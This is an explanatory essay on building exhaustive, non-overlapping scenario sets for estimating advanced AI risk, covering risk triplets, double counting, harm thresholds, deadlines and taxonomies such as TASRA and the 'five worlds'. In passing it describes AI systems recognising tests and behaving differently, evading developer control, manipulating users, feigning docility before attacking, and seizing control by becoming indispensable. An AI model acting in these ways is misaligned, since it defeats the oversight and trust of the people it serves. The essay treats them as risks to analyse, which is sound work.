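# Building exhaustive scenario sets for advanced AI risk

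## What a scenario set is and why it must cover everything without overlap

A scenario set is a list of the ways the future could go, written so that an analyst can assign a probability to each. The method developed in the nuclear industry. For the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, engineers split a reactor catastrophe into smaller events, estimated the chance of each and combined the results. Analysts of advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) are now trying to do something similar for harms such as AI-assisted biological attacks or the loss of human control over AI systems. Regulation creates some of the demand for this work. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to modeling systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman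 and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have not agreed on what those methods are.

Every method of estimating total risk adds up the risks of the scenarios on a list. The sum is right only if the list leaves nothing out and counts nothing twice.

### The basic terms

The table defines the main terms with two invented examples. In one, a traveller holds a ticket for a 9 a.m. flight. In the other, an analyst asks whether AI will help cause a long power cut in a certain country within five years.

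| Term | Meaning | The flight | The power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A description of one way the future could go, usually standing for a whole class of similar futures | Traffic holds up the taxi and the traveller takes an afternoon flight | Criminals use an AI system to attack a grid operator and the lights stay off for ten days |
| Outcome | The end state a scenario leads to, described without saying how it came about | The traveller does not leave that day | A power cut of more than a week |
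| Pathway | A chain of causes leading to an outcome | A traffic jam, a closed check-in desk, no free seat until tomorrow | An AI-assisted intrusion, a failed defence, damaged equipment |
| Threat model | An account of how a particular harm would come about: who or what causes it, by what means and under what conditions | Pickpockets on a crowded airport train take passports from open bags | A criminal group extorts poorly defended grid operators and leaves the skilled work to an AI system |
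| Partition | A list that is exhaustive (at least one item must come true) and mutually exclusive (at most one can) | Takes off by 10 a.m.; takes off later that day; does not take off that day | No AI-related cut of a day or more; the longest lasts one to seven days; the longest lasts more than seven days |
| Catch-all category | The item that holds every possibility not named elsewhere on the list | "Any other cause of delay" | "Any other AI-related cause" |

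The scenario set, or state space, is the full list of outcomes to which the analyst assigns probabilities. It should be a partition, meaning that the outcomes cover every possibility without overlap, so that the probabilities sum to one.

Outcomes and pathways are easy to confuse, and most double counting starts with that confusion. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, pictured a system moving along its planned course until an initiating event knocks it off. A tree of possible continuations branches out from that event, and each branch stops at an end state. Branches from two different trees can arrive at the same end state. The traveller stuck overnight is in the same position whether the cause was the traffic, the passport or both. The causes of delay can therefore overlap, even though the three take-off times exclude one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes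 the same separation for AI. It treats initiating mechanisms, among them harmful human use, organisational failure and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend), separately from the endpoints they might lead to, and allows that the mechanisms can interact. A developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes and places threat scenarios under each.

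The meanings of "scenario" and "threat model" vary across the literature. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events from a hazard to a harm, which is a pathway in the terms above. Planners use "scenario" more broadly. Van Notten (2003), for example, worked with "descriptions of possible futures" that reflect different perspectives. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, thought another new definition would not help and assembled a shared one from published definitions. As for "threat model", Touzet and colleagues usually reserve threat modelling for cases with an adversary who intends harm. On the forum LessWrong, a definition credited to Rohin Shah combines an account of how people arrive at artificial general intelligence (AGI) with one of how AGI leads to existential catastrophe.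 An analyst who uses the adversarial definition and lists only threat models will leave out accidents.

### Risk as a set of triplets

The standard definition of risk behind this kind of work comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To analyse a risk, they argued, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ identifies the scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk R is the whole set:

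R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Suppose the traveller gives a probability of 0.90 to leaving on time, 0.07 to leaving six hours late and 0.03 to leaving 24 hours late. Kaplan and Garrick then sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst. The chance of a delay of at least 24 hours is 0.03, and the chance of a delay of at least six hours is 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10. These sums form a risk curve when plotted against damage.

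They preferred the curve to the more familiar formula "probability times consequence". That formula gives the traveller an expected delay of 0.07 × 6 + 0.03 × 24 = 1.14 hours, which doesn't occur in any of the three scenarios. It also treats a 3% chance of losing a day as equal to a 72% chance of losing one hour, since both products are 0.72. This is a serious defect for catastrophes, because the analyst wants to see the rare, enormous losses.

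An event that has never happened can still be given a probability. Kaplan and Garrick treated probability as a measure of a state of knowledge and set its scale with a lottery basket of well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving an event a probability of 0.03 means being as confident that it will happen as that a coupon drawn from the basket will be numbered 30 or lower. This meaning doesn't depend on a record of past cases, though such a record would help in choosing the number.

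Kaplan and Garrick also observed that the scenarios on such a list "are really categories of scenarios". "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. This partly answers a critic of the Reactor Safety Study who objected that the true list of scenarios is infinite, so any finite analysis must be incomplete. A finite number of categories can cover infinitely many futures if one of them is a catch-all, which Kaplan and Garrick labelled "other". In a footnote they added that the categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears in more than one. The risk curve depends on this, because adding up probabilities starting from the worst scenario gives a correct total only when the categories cannot occur together.

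The standard of completeness for a scenario set has changed over time. In 1981 the set held all the scenarios the analysts could think of. By 1997 Kaplan was marking it with a subscript "c" for "complete", though he conceded that in practice this might mean all the important ones. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, then acknowledged that different methods of finding scenarios yield different sets for the same problem. They revised the definition so that any written list is an approximation to a "true" set belonging to the problem itself. This seems the right way to read an AI scenario set too, since two competent teams will produce different lists, each only an approximation to the true set.

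More recently, *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) argued that the triplet definition is too vague to support an analysis until someone specifies what kind of quantity the likelihood and the consequence are. This criticism is fair, but it is a reason to specify those quantities for each problem rather than to drop the definition.

### What overlaps and gaps do to the numbers

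In the power cut example, the outcome is an AI-related cut lasting more than a week within five years. The analyst has two pathways, and the probabilities here are invented. In A, criminals use AI to attack the grid and cause the cut, with probability 0.03. In B, an AI system that controls part of the grid malfunctions and causes the cut, with probability 0.02. The probability that both contribute to the same cut is 0.005.

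The tempting total is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. To see the mistake, picture 1,000 equally likely futures. Pathway A occurs in 30 of them and B in 20, but five futures belong to both groups, and simple addition counts those five twice. Only 45 futures contain the power cut:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.045

The size of the error depends on how strongly the pathways are correlated. If A and B were independent, the overlap would be 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, which is hardly worth correcting. If B happened only in futures where A also happened, the overlap would be the full 0.02 and the true total would be 0.03. Independence is a poor default assumption for AI, because a single cause, such as a jump in AI capabilities or a rush to deploy the systems, can make several pathways more likely at once.

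With two pathways the subtraction is easy. Ten pathways have 45 pairwise overlaps, and after those come the overlaps among three or more. A partition removes the problem at the root:

| Category | Futures out of 1,000 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 25 | 0.025 |
| B only | 15 | 0.015 |
| Both A and B | 5 | 0.005 |
| Neither: no AI-related cut of more than a week | 955 | 0.955 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.000 |

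The analyst can now add any rows without correcting for overlap, but the table may still be wrong. Suppose the long cut also happens in ten other futures, in a third way that nobody listed. The true total is then 55 in 1,000, so the estimate of 45 is 18% too low. The coverage of the named pathways (the share of the total risk they account for) is 82%. Because the analyst filled the last row by subtraction, it includes the ten missing futures and holds 955 instead of 945. The column still adds up to 1,000, so a correct sum is no evidence that the list is complete.

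Overlaps raise the total and gaps lower it, so the two mistakes partly cancel. The uncorrected total of 0.05 is closer to the true value of 0.055 than the 0.045 left after removing overlaps. An analyst who removes overlaps without looking for gaps can therefore make the estimate less accurate, even though the method has improved.

AI risk models normally have gaps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) assumes that the space of risks is vast and that not all scenarios can or need to be modelled. It recommends pruning the candidates by historical data and plausibility, adding some novel ones for diversity, and checking the selection with specialists. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can still show which pathway dominates or which safeguard helps more,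 but it is much less useful to a regulator who needs to know that the risk is below some limit.

### Why AI is harder than a reactor

A reactor has one job and a known set of parts, so engineers can go through the parts and ask how each might fail. Advanced AI systems have no single job and no comparable list of parts. People use the same model for software, medical questions and company accounts, and each new use can bring failures that were not possible before. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers fit these systems to data instead of assembling them from designed parts, so they lack a full account of the systems' internal logic.

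People usually discover that a list was incomplete when something happens that wasn't on it. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that analysts worry about have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a model is valid without outcomes to test it against, yet the purpose of the model is to help avoid those outcomes.

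Attackers, unlike pipes, also study the defences they face. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers use what they learned from the first 100 failed attempts in the 101st. Treating the attempts as independent draws from one distribution would understate the chance that one eventually succeeds. AI systems may respond to testing as well. Workshop participants raised evaluation awareness, where a system recognises that it is being tested, so its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

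Defining a comprehensive set of scenarios is hard in nuclear engineering too, though less so than for advanced AI. *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) found no consensus on what "comprehensive" means for a waste repository. Unlike an advanced AI system, a repository can't try to outwit people or gain new capabilities every few months.

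### Partitions, catalogues and planning stories

Many so-called lists of AI scenarios were never meant to be assigned probabilities that sum to one. A catalogue of risks, for example, sorts things to worry about under headings. The best-known is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Most of the risks fit under 24 headings. A catalogue is useful for checking that no familiar risk has been missed and for dividing up work. Overlapping headings do no harm in these uses, but if someone adds up the headings' probabilities, the overlaps are counted more than once.

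For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the 24 headings in a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous reasoning and may revise their answers. On a business-as-usual course, the experts gave 18 of the 24 headings at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. If the headings were treated as non-overlapping scenarios, the probabilities of those 18 alone would add up to at least 180%.

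The experts did not contradict themselves, because the sum, at least 1.8, is the expected *number of headings* under which a catastrophe occurs, not the probability of at least one catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities alone received 21.5%, so if one person held all these averages as beliefs, the probability of at least one catastrophe could be anything from 21.5% to 100%, depending on the overlaps. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

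Their supplement nevertheless describes the taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. In another footnote, they acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and say they filed each risk under the most relevant heading. This separates descriptions of risks, but one future can still fall under several headings. Suppose a race between companies leads one of them to release an unsafe system, regulators fail to act, and terrorists use the system to build a weapon. That future falls under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

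Planning stories are a handful of detailed, contrasting futures that a planner writes to examine how a policy would fare in each. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) documents how widely governments rely on them. The British government, for example, recommends scenario analysis where the future is significantly uncertain in its Green Book, the guidance on appraising policies and projects. Such stories need not be probable, and vivid detail helps people notice where a plan would fail. But every added detail excludes some futures, so even a good set of stories covers only a small part of what could happen. Some sets also leave futures out deliberately. The European Union built a set of scenarios in its 2011 Energy Roadmap around cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80% by 2050, which excludes futures where Europe misses the target. Someone who gave four such scenarios a probability of 25%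 each would be treating that failure as impossible.

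## Fixing the question, the deadline and the level of detail

The European Union's Energy Roadmap fixed its emissions target before setting out any scenarios, which ruled out scenarios where the target was missed. An analyst who builds a partition makes similar choices at the start: which decision the list will serve, how much harm counts, what the deadline is, which conditions to assume, and how to judge later which outcome occurred. If these choices are wrong, even a perfect partition will address the wrong question.

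From here on, one invented example runs through the text. A government ministry has a fixed safety budget that lasts until the end of 2035. It can spend the money on preparing for epidemics, on protecting power and water supplies or on supervising AI developers, and it hires an analyst to estimate the danger. They settle on this question:

*Will an event in which AI was a necessary cause kill at least one million people within twelve months, before 1 January 2036?*

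All the numbers attached to this example are illustrative.

### The decision the list will serve

Jackson and colleagues argue that a regulator needs a model that is clearest near a risk limit to find out whether an AI system has crossed it. To choose between safeguards, the regulator needs a model that traces how each safeguard interrupts a chain of causes. A single model that has to do both is likely to distort the answers. The ministry is choosing between safeguards, so its officials need a list of scenarios. A single probability of disaster would help them judge how worried to be, but not decide where to spend money.

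The size of the decision also matters, as Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, shows with the precautionary principle. Roughly, the principle is that people should avoid policies with a serious enough chance of doing very great harm. Releasing one slightly better AI system adds very little to the chance of catastrophe, so the principle permits it, but it may forbid the whole series of releases. In an invented example, 500 independent releases that each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 carry a combined risk of about 4.9%. The ministry's question covers every AI system and every developer up to the deadline, which suits a national budget but would be of little use to a company deciding whether to release one model.

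### How much harm counts

The best-known legal threshold is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most capable AI models. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Summaries, including the one by Jackson and colleagues, often leave out the serious injuries, although 51 of them would meet the threshold without any deaths.

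In other respects it is narrower. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

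A medical chatbot that gave thousands of patients the same wrong dose would probably fall outside the definition, however many of them died.

The figure of 50 is not a natural boundary. An earlier version of California's bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act also started higher, at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that lawmakers there have since adopted California's wording. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft federal bill for which Anthropic chose the same figures as California.

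Researchers usually have much larger harms in mind. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people.

| Definition | Harm that counts | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | A single incident and one of three kinds of conduct |
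| The running example | At least one million deaths | Within twelve months, before 2036, with AI as a necessary cause |
| The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues | For example, more than one million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Within five years |
| Catastrophic risk, Grey and Segerie | About 10% of humanity affected | Recovery remains possible |
| Permanent disempowerment, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course | No realistic way to restore it; no deaths required |

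A low death threshold gives the analyst more past cases to learn from, but most of the probability goes to accidents that hospitals and insurers already know how to handle. A high threshold limits the question to events that would overwhelm a country, and there are few records of those. Any single threshold also ignores differences in the death toll below it, so a threshold of one million treats 999,999 deaths the same as none. The analyst can reduce this problem by also asking the question at 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, which gives three points on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve.

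### The deadline, the conditions and the judge

Without a deadline, nobody could ever answer the question with a "no". The ministry's question has two time limits. The first is that a million people must die within twelve months. A disease that killed 75,000 people a month for two years wouldn't count, because it would kill 1.8 million in total but never more than 900,000 in any twelve months. The second is the deadline, and the ministry decides that the millionth death must come before it. This excludes an epidemic that began in November 2035 but didn't pass a million deaths until the following spring.

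Most analyses of AI risk also assume something about the world in which the danger arises. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explores whether many lesser harms from AI could combine into a catastrophe. He explicitly assumes that no single actor dominates the world in the coming decades, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent pursues limitless aims. These assumptions describe only how the period begins, since Bales allows extreme concentrations of power to develop later.

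A probability estimated under such assumptions holds only in the futures that satisfy them. Suppose the analyst gives the million-death event a probability of 2% if AI keeps improving quickly and 0.4% if progress stalls, and thinks quick improvement 75% likely. The overall probability is

0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.004 = 0.016

or 1.6%. Reporting the 2% without its condition would overstate the risk by a quarter. The running example attaches no conditions, so its probabilities have to average over fast progress, slow progress, wars and everything else. To compare two budgets, the analyst would have to estimate the probabilities twice, once under each.

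Someone must eventually judge what happened, and the hard part will be deciding whether AI caused it. AI was a *necessary* cause if the deaths would not have reached a million without it. California's phrase, "materially contribute", is easier to satisfy. A group that used AI to save a month's work on a weapon might meet California's test, but it would fail the ministry's if it could have finished the weapon anyway. Jackson and colleagues report that it is hard to tell how much of an incident was due to an AI system and how much to the people using it. Public registers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's part, even when other sources confirm it. As AI spreads into ordinary work, there will also be fewer attacks made without AI to use for comparison.

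The ministry therefore appoints a panel now, to rule by the end of 2037. The panel will take the middle of the published estimates of the death toll and decide whether, more probably than not, fewer than a million people would have died without AI. "AI" means AI systems in general, so the comparison is the same even if a rival product could have done the same damage. "An event" means deaths that trace back to one connected chain of causes, so the panel will not combine the deaths from fifty unrelated accidents. Another client could reasonably choose differently on every point. But the client has to choose before experts estimate probabilities, because two experts with different rules in mind will seem to disagree about the world when they are only answering different questions.

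### What falls under "no such event"

Exactly one of the question's two possible answers will turn out to be true, so "such an event" and "no such event" form a partition. However, "no such event" includes some of the futures the ministry may fear most.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. A *decisive* catastrophe is abrupt and large, and the usual example is a takeover by a superintelligent AI system. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken institutions, markets and trust, until a further shock triggers a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

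The ministry's question suits decisive catastrophes that kill people. It can also cover an accumulative catastrophe that ends in a collapse, which might kill millions within a year, but only if the collapse comes before the deadline and the panel can trace it to AI. Kasirzadeh's illustration takes place in 2040, after the ministry's deadline. By then fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. If a war then destroyed that society, the panel would struggle to say whether AI had been necessary for the collapse.

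Some losses involve no collapse. Bales describes "systemic control loss", in which governments and companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because those that refuse fall behind their competitors. Eventually no human is in control. Bales also counts a lasting concentration of power among very few people as a possible existential catastrophe. People could be alive in both cases, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment in a way that also allows for material prosperity. Without mass deaths, both futures fall under "no such event", alongside the futures in which AI goes well.

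*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that accounts of slow disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or unrest might well interrupt that progress. This is a reason to give slow disempowerment a lower probability, but the analyst can do so only if it is a separate item in the scenario set.

Published classifications can have the same weakness. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne classify the ways humanity might survive powerful AI, and they define an existential threat in terms of extinction, partial extinction or a serious threat to people's autonomy. Vredenburgh replies that this leaves out wellbeing. If AI systems outcompeted people for resources, everyone might live on in misery, and she thinks this should also count as an existential threat.

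Before fixing the threshold, an analyst can check for this problem by asking the client to describe several disasters and seeing where each would fall. If the ministry's officials describe a country run by machines, where people can't regain control, they need a separate item for it.

### Savage's small worlds

An analyst who starts dividing items has no obvious place to stop. "At least one million deaths" covers both a disease that kills one million people in a single country and a famine that kills 400 million across fifty. The statistician Leonard Savage faced this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a person lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability and chooses the act with the best expected result. But any usable list describes only what Savage called a small world, in which each item merges many futures that differ in ways the list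 ignores.

*The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), by Savage's son, quotes the proverbs Savage used to contrast his theory, "Look before you leap", with the opposing view, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory where nobody can consider every possibility in advance. Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) explains why. The theory requires only that a person's judgements be consistent. To make them consistent, people imagine what they would believe after each piece of news they might receive, and revise their first guesses where these conflict. Nobody can finish that work in a large world. Critics who object that the theory presupposes an exhaustive list of events, as *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) points out, are therefore repeating Savage's own worry.

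A list of scenarios can be incomplete or too coarse. Dietrich illustrates both faults with a planner choosing a site for a nuclear plant on an island. The list is not exhaustive if the planner never thinks of a tsunami, and it is too coarse if the planner thinks of one but makes too few distinctions. A catch-all category turns the first fault into the second, because the list then covers the tsunami but lumps it together with everything else the planner missed.

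Items that are too coarse can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the ministry compares an epidemic plan with a general emergency plan. The analyst, who has a pandemic in mind, assumes that the epidemic plan would halve the expected deaths from a million-death event and that the general plan would cut them by 20%, so the epidemic plan looks better. A colleague then divides the item by cause and judges that epidemics account for only a fifth of those expected deaths. The epidemic plan does nothing about the rest, so it cuts the total by 0.2 × 50% = 10%, less than the general plan's 20%.

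Savage would reply that an ideal analyst had the 10% in mind from the start. According to *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), he treated everything not explicit in a model as implicit in it, so spelling it out could not alter the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* argues instead that added detail does alter choices and that people should enlarge their models over time. This second view seems more realistic for AI risk, where analysts often don't know what a broad item contains until they try to divide it.

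### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

A forecaster can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrated this with chess. Someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner can be almost certain who will win without knowing the grandmaster's next move. A spectator who could reliably predict every move would be as strong a player as the grandmaster. To predict the winner, the spectator needs to know what the grandmaster is trying to do and how large the gap in skill is.

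If an AI system far more capable than people had aims that conflicted with theirs, an analyst could expect the system to get its way without knowing how. Failure to think of a convincing pathway would be only weak evidence against that outcome. A scenario set should therefore not give an outcome a probability of zero just because nobody can describe how it would happen.

The comparison with a chess grandmaster applies only once the game has started. It gives no evidence about whether anyone will build such a system before 2036, or whether its aims will conflict with ours. A spectator can also be confident that the grandmaster will win without knowing whether the game will last 20 moves or 60, and the answer to a question with a deadline can depend on that timing.

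The definition of winning also matters. A grandmaster teaching a child may prefer to lose. An AI system that wanted control might get it by making itself indispensable, which would kill nobody and count as "no such event". Chess has a fixed list of endings, and Binmore notes that a game is a small world almost by definition. An analyst of AI risk has to write the list of possible endings first, and may omit the one that occurs.

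Some scenarios have no dominant player, so the forecaster has to study the pathways instead. When an AI system that runs a hospital network fails by accident, nobody is trying to bring about the result. In Bales's systemic control loss, the harm emerges from many competing groups, none of which intends it. Where attackers and defenders both use capable AI, the gap in skill may be too small to favour either side.

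### When to split an item

Each item added for more detail needs its own probability, and the evidence on AI risk is thin. The workshop participants whom Jackson and colleagues consulted doubted that the data now available justified complex models, since fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy and make results depend heavily on poorly grounded assumptions. There is also no natural smallest unit. Bales points out that one could divide the harm from disinformation into the harm from what people spread on Monday, on Tuesday, and so on.

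A workable test is to split an item only if doing so could change the decision or the evidence the analyst looks for. Rough estimates can be enough to apply it. In the budget example, the epidemic plan beats the general plan only if epidemics account for more than 40% of the expected deaths, because half of 40% is 20%. If the experts' rough guesses run from 10% to 60%, the analyst should make the split. If all the guesses are below 30%, the general plan wins either way, and the item can stay whole for this decision.

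An item can also be worth splitting when the spending would stay the same, if the analyst would look for different evidence about each part. Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a disease. They might have stolen the system from its developer or downloaded it after a public release. The ministry would buy the same vaccines in both cases. But to estimate the chance of theft, the analyst would examine the developer's security, and to estimate the danger from a public release, the analyst would look for tests of how much the system helps people without training in biology. Splitting the item by the month in which the deaths begin would change neither the vaccines nor the evidence the analyst looks for.

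## Dividing the outcomes so that none overlap

Once analysts know which distinctions matter to the decision, they have to define them so that every possible future fits exactly one scenario. One way is to ask a sequence of yes-or-no questions, which produces a tree with a few branches. Another is to choose several properties and list every combination of their values, which produces a grid with many cells. It is easier to assign probabilities with a tree, but a grid makes mixed cases harder to overlook.

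### Sorting futures with yes-or-no questions

A yes-or-no question splits a set of futures into two groups, and another question can split either group again. As long as every question has a definite answer, each future ends up in exactly one of the final groups, however many questions are asked. Engineers use the same logic in fault trees, which start from a failure and branch into the conditions that could have caused it.

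Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, built such a tree for AI. It starts with society-scale harm caused by AI technology and uses five questions about the technology's creators to sort that harm into six types. A "no" ends the sorting, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question | Type if the answer is "no" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, mainly accountable for creating the technology? | 1: Diffusion of responsibility | In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes |
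| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2: Bigger than expected | A company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3: Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | 4: Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that makes its users cause problems for one another |
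| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5: Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists create an AI system for an attack |

A "yes" to the last question gives Type 6, state weaponisation, such as the use of AI weapons in a war.

Critch and Russell warn that an exhaustive list can still be useless. For example, dividing outcomes by whether the day of the month is a prime number would give an exhaustive list of two items, but nobody would learn anything from it. They chose to divide by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might reduce them.

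Types 2 to 6 in Critch and Russell's scheme all depend on a creator's intentions, but some harms have no single creator. Critch and Russell therefore describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five are not exhaustive. They fault an earlier taxonomy, by Roman Yampolskiy, for presuming that the creators of an AI system share one intention. Type 1 works as a hedge, but it groups harms that have little in common. Besides the flash crash, it includes their story of a "production web", in which fully automated companies trade with one another until they no longer serve people and use up the land, water and air that people need.

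Harm done by users is harder to classify with the tree. Suppose a company writes software to pilot delivery drones, and terrorists adapt it to carry explosives. Critch and Russell use almost this example to illustrate Type 5. But the tree's questions are about the creators, and the company meant no harm. If it expected a major impact and no serious risk, the attack falls under Type 3. If it saw the danger and sold the software anyway, the attack falls under Type 4. If the software was a research prototype that nobody expected to matter, the attack falls under Type 2, whose description includes "an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype". The same attack can therefore fall under any of three types, depending on what the company expected, but none of them is Type 5, the type named after criminals.

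One fix is to count anyone who modifies a system as one of its creators. That moves the drone attack to Type 5, but not the case of a poisoner who gets advice from an unmodified chatbot. The tree is still a partition, since each case has one place, but Type 3 then contains both terrorist attacks and honest mistakes, which call for different safeguards.

Questions about a group's state of mind also need a rule for cases where its members disagree. In Critch and Russell's story for Type 4, some employees complain that nobody is properly checking whether the product benefits its users, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. Whether "the creators" in this story expected harm depends on whose expectations count.

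### A tree of good and bad futures

Other trees sort whole futures instead of harms. The best-known example for AI comes from two computer scientists, Aaronson and Barak (2023), in *Five Worlds of AI*. If AI progress soon runs out of steam, the result is "AI-Fizzle". If it doesn't, the next question is whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form, and each answer then divides into a good world and a bad one:

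| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation recognisably continues | "Futurama": AI remains a tool and does much more good than harm, like earlier technological revolutions | "AI-Dystopia": similar technology brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite |
| It does not | "Singularia": AI systems far beyond human ability treat people kindly and provide abundance | "Paperclipalypse": such systems are hostile or indifferent to people, who die out |

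Aaronson and Barak modelled their essay on a 1995 essay by Russell Impagliazzo, which described five possible worlds for complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude one another, but nothing guarantees that the AI worlds do the same. Aaronson and Barak say they did not try to be exhaustive, that the real future may be a mixture, and that humanity could move from one world to another.

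A history can move from one world to another, which is a problem because the tree doesn't set a date for judging the outcome. In Paperclipalypse, the AI systems may pretend to be the docile tools of Futurama until conditions are right for an attack. A judge could honestly classify the same history as Futurama one year and Paperclipalypse the next.

Another problem is that people disagree about which outcomes are good or bad. Aaronson and Barak accept that some people might call a world Futurama that others would call AI-Dystopia, just as people disagree about whether today's civilisation is a triumph or an injustice. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson replied that it could belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers life as a cyborg to be heaven, hell or neither. Another reader wanted to distinguish Singularia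 from Paperclipalypse by whether any beings, human or not, lead joyful lives.

A deadline solves only the problem of timing. Metaculus' forecasting question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is due to resolve on 1 January 2050. A group of 245 forecasters gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. The combined 56.2% for Futurama and AI-Dystopia is more informative than the gap between them, because two forecasters who expect the same events may disagree about which of the two worlds those events belong to.

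The five worlds are useful for thinking about regulation. Aaronson and Barak argue that regulation matters little if AI fizzles, that it could keep Futurama from turning into AI-Dystopia, and that anything short of draconian measures might be futile against Paperclipalypse. The worlds are much less useful to the ministry in the running example. An AI-related disaster that killed a million people could happen in Futurama, where negligent and malicious people still cause harm, so the ministry could not use them to decide how to divide its budget.

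### Crossing several properties

A grid starts from properties that can occur together and has one cell for each combination of them. With k yes-or-no properties there are 2ᵏ cells, so three properties give eight cells and ten give 1,024. A future with two of the properties falls in a different cell from a future with only one.

General morphological analysis extends this to properties with more than two values. The analyst chooses the dimensions of the problem, lists the possible values of each, and forms every combination. The analyst then compares the values in pairs and removes every combination that contains an impossible pair. The remaining combinations form a partition only if the values on each dimension are exhaustive and mutually exclusive.

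Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to advanced AI. They used 14 dimensions, including the speed of the transition to advanced AI, the kind of organisation that develops it and the strength of international governance. Four dimensions have four possible conditions each and ten have three, so the number of combinations is

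4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544

(Kilian and colleagues count 47 conditions in all, but the factors in their own calculation add up to 46.)

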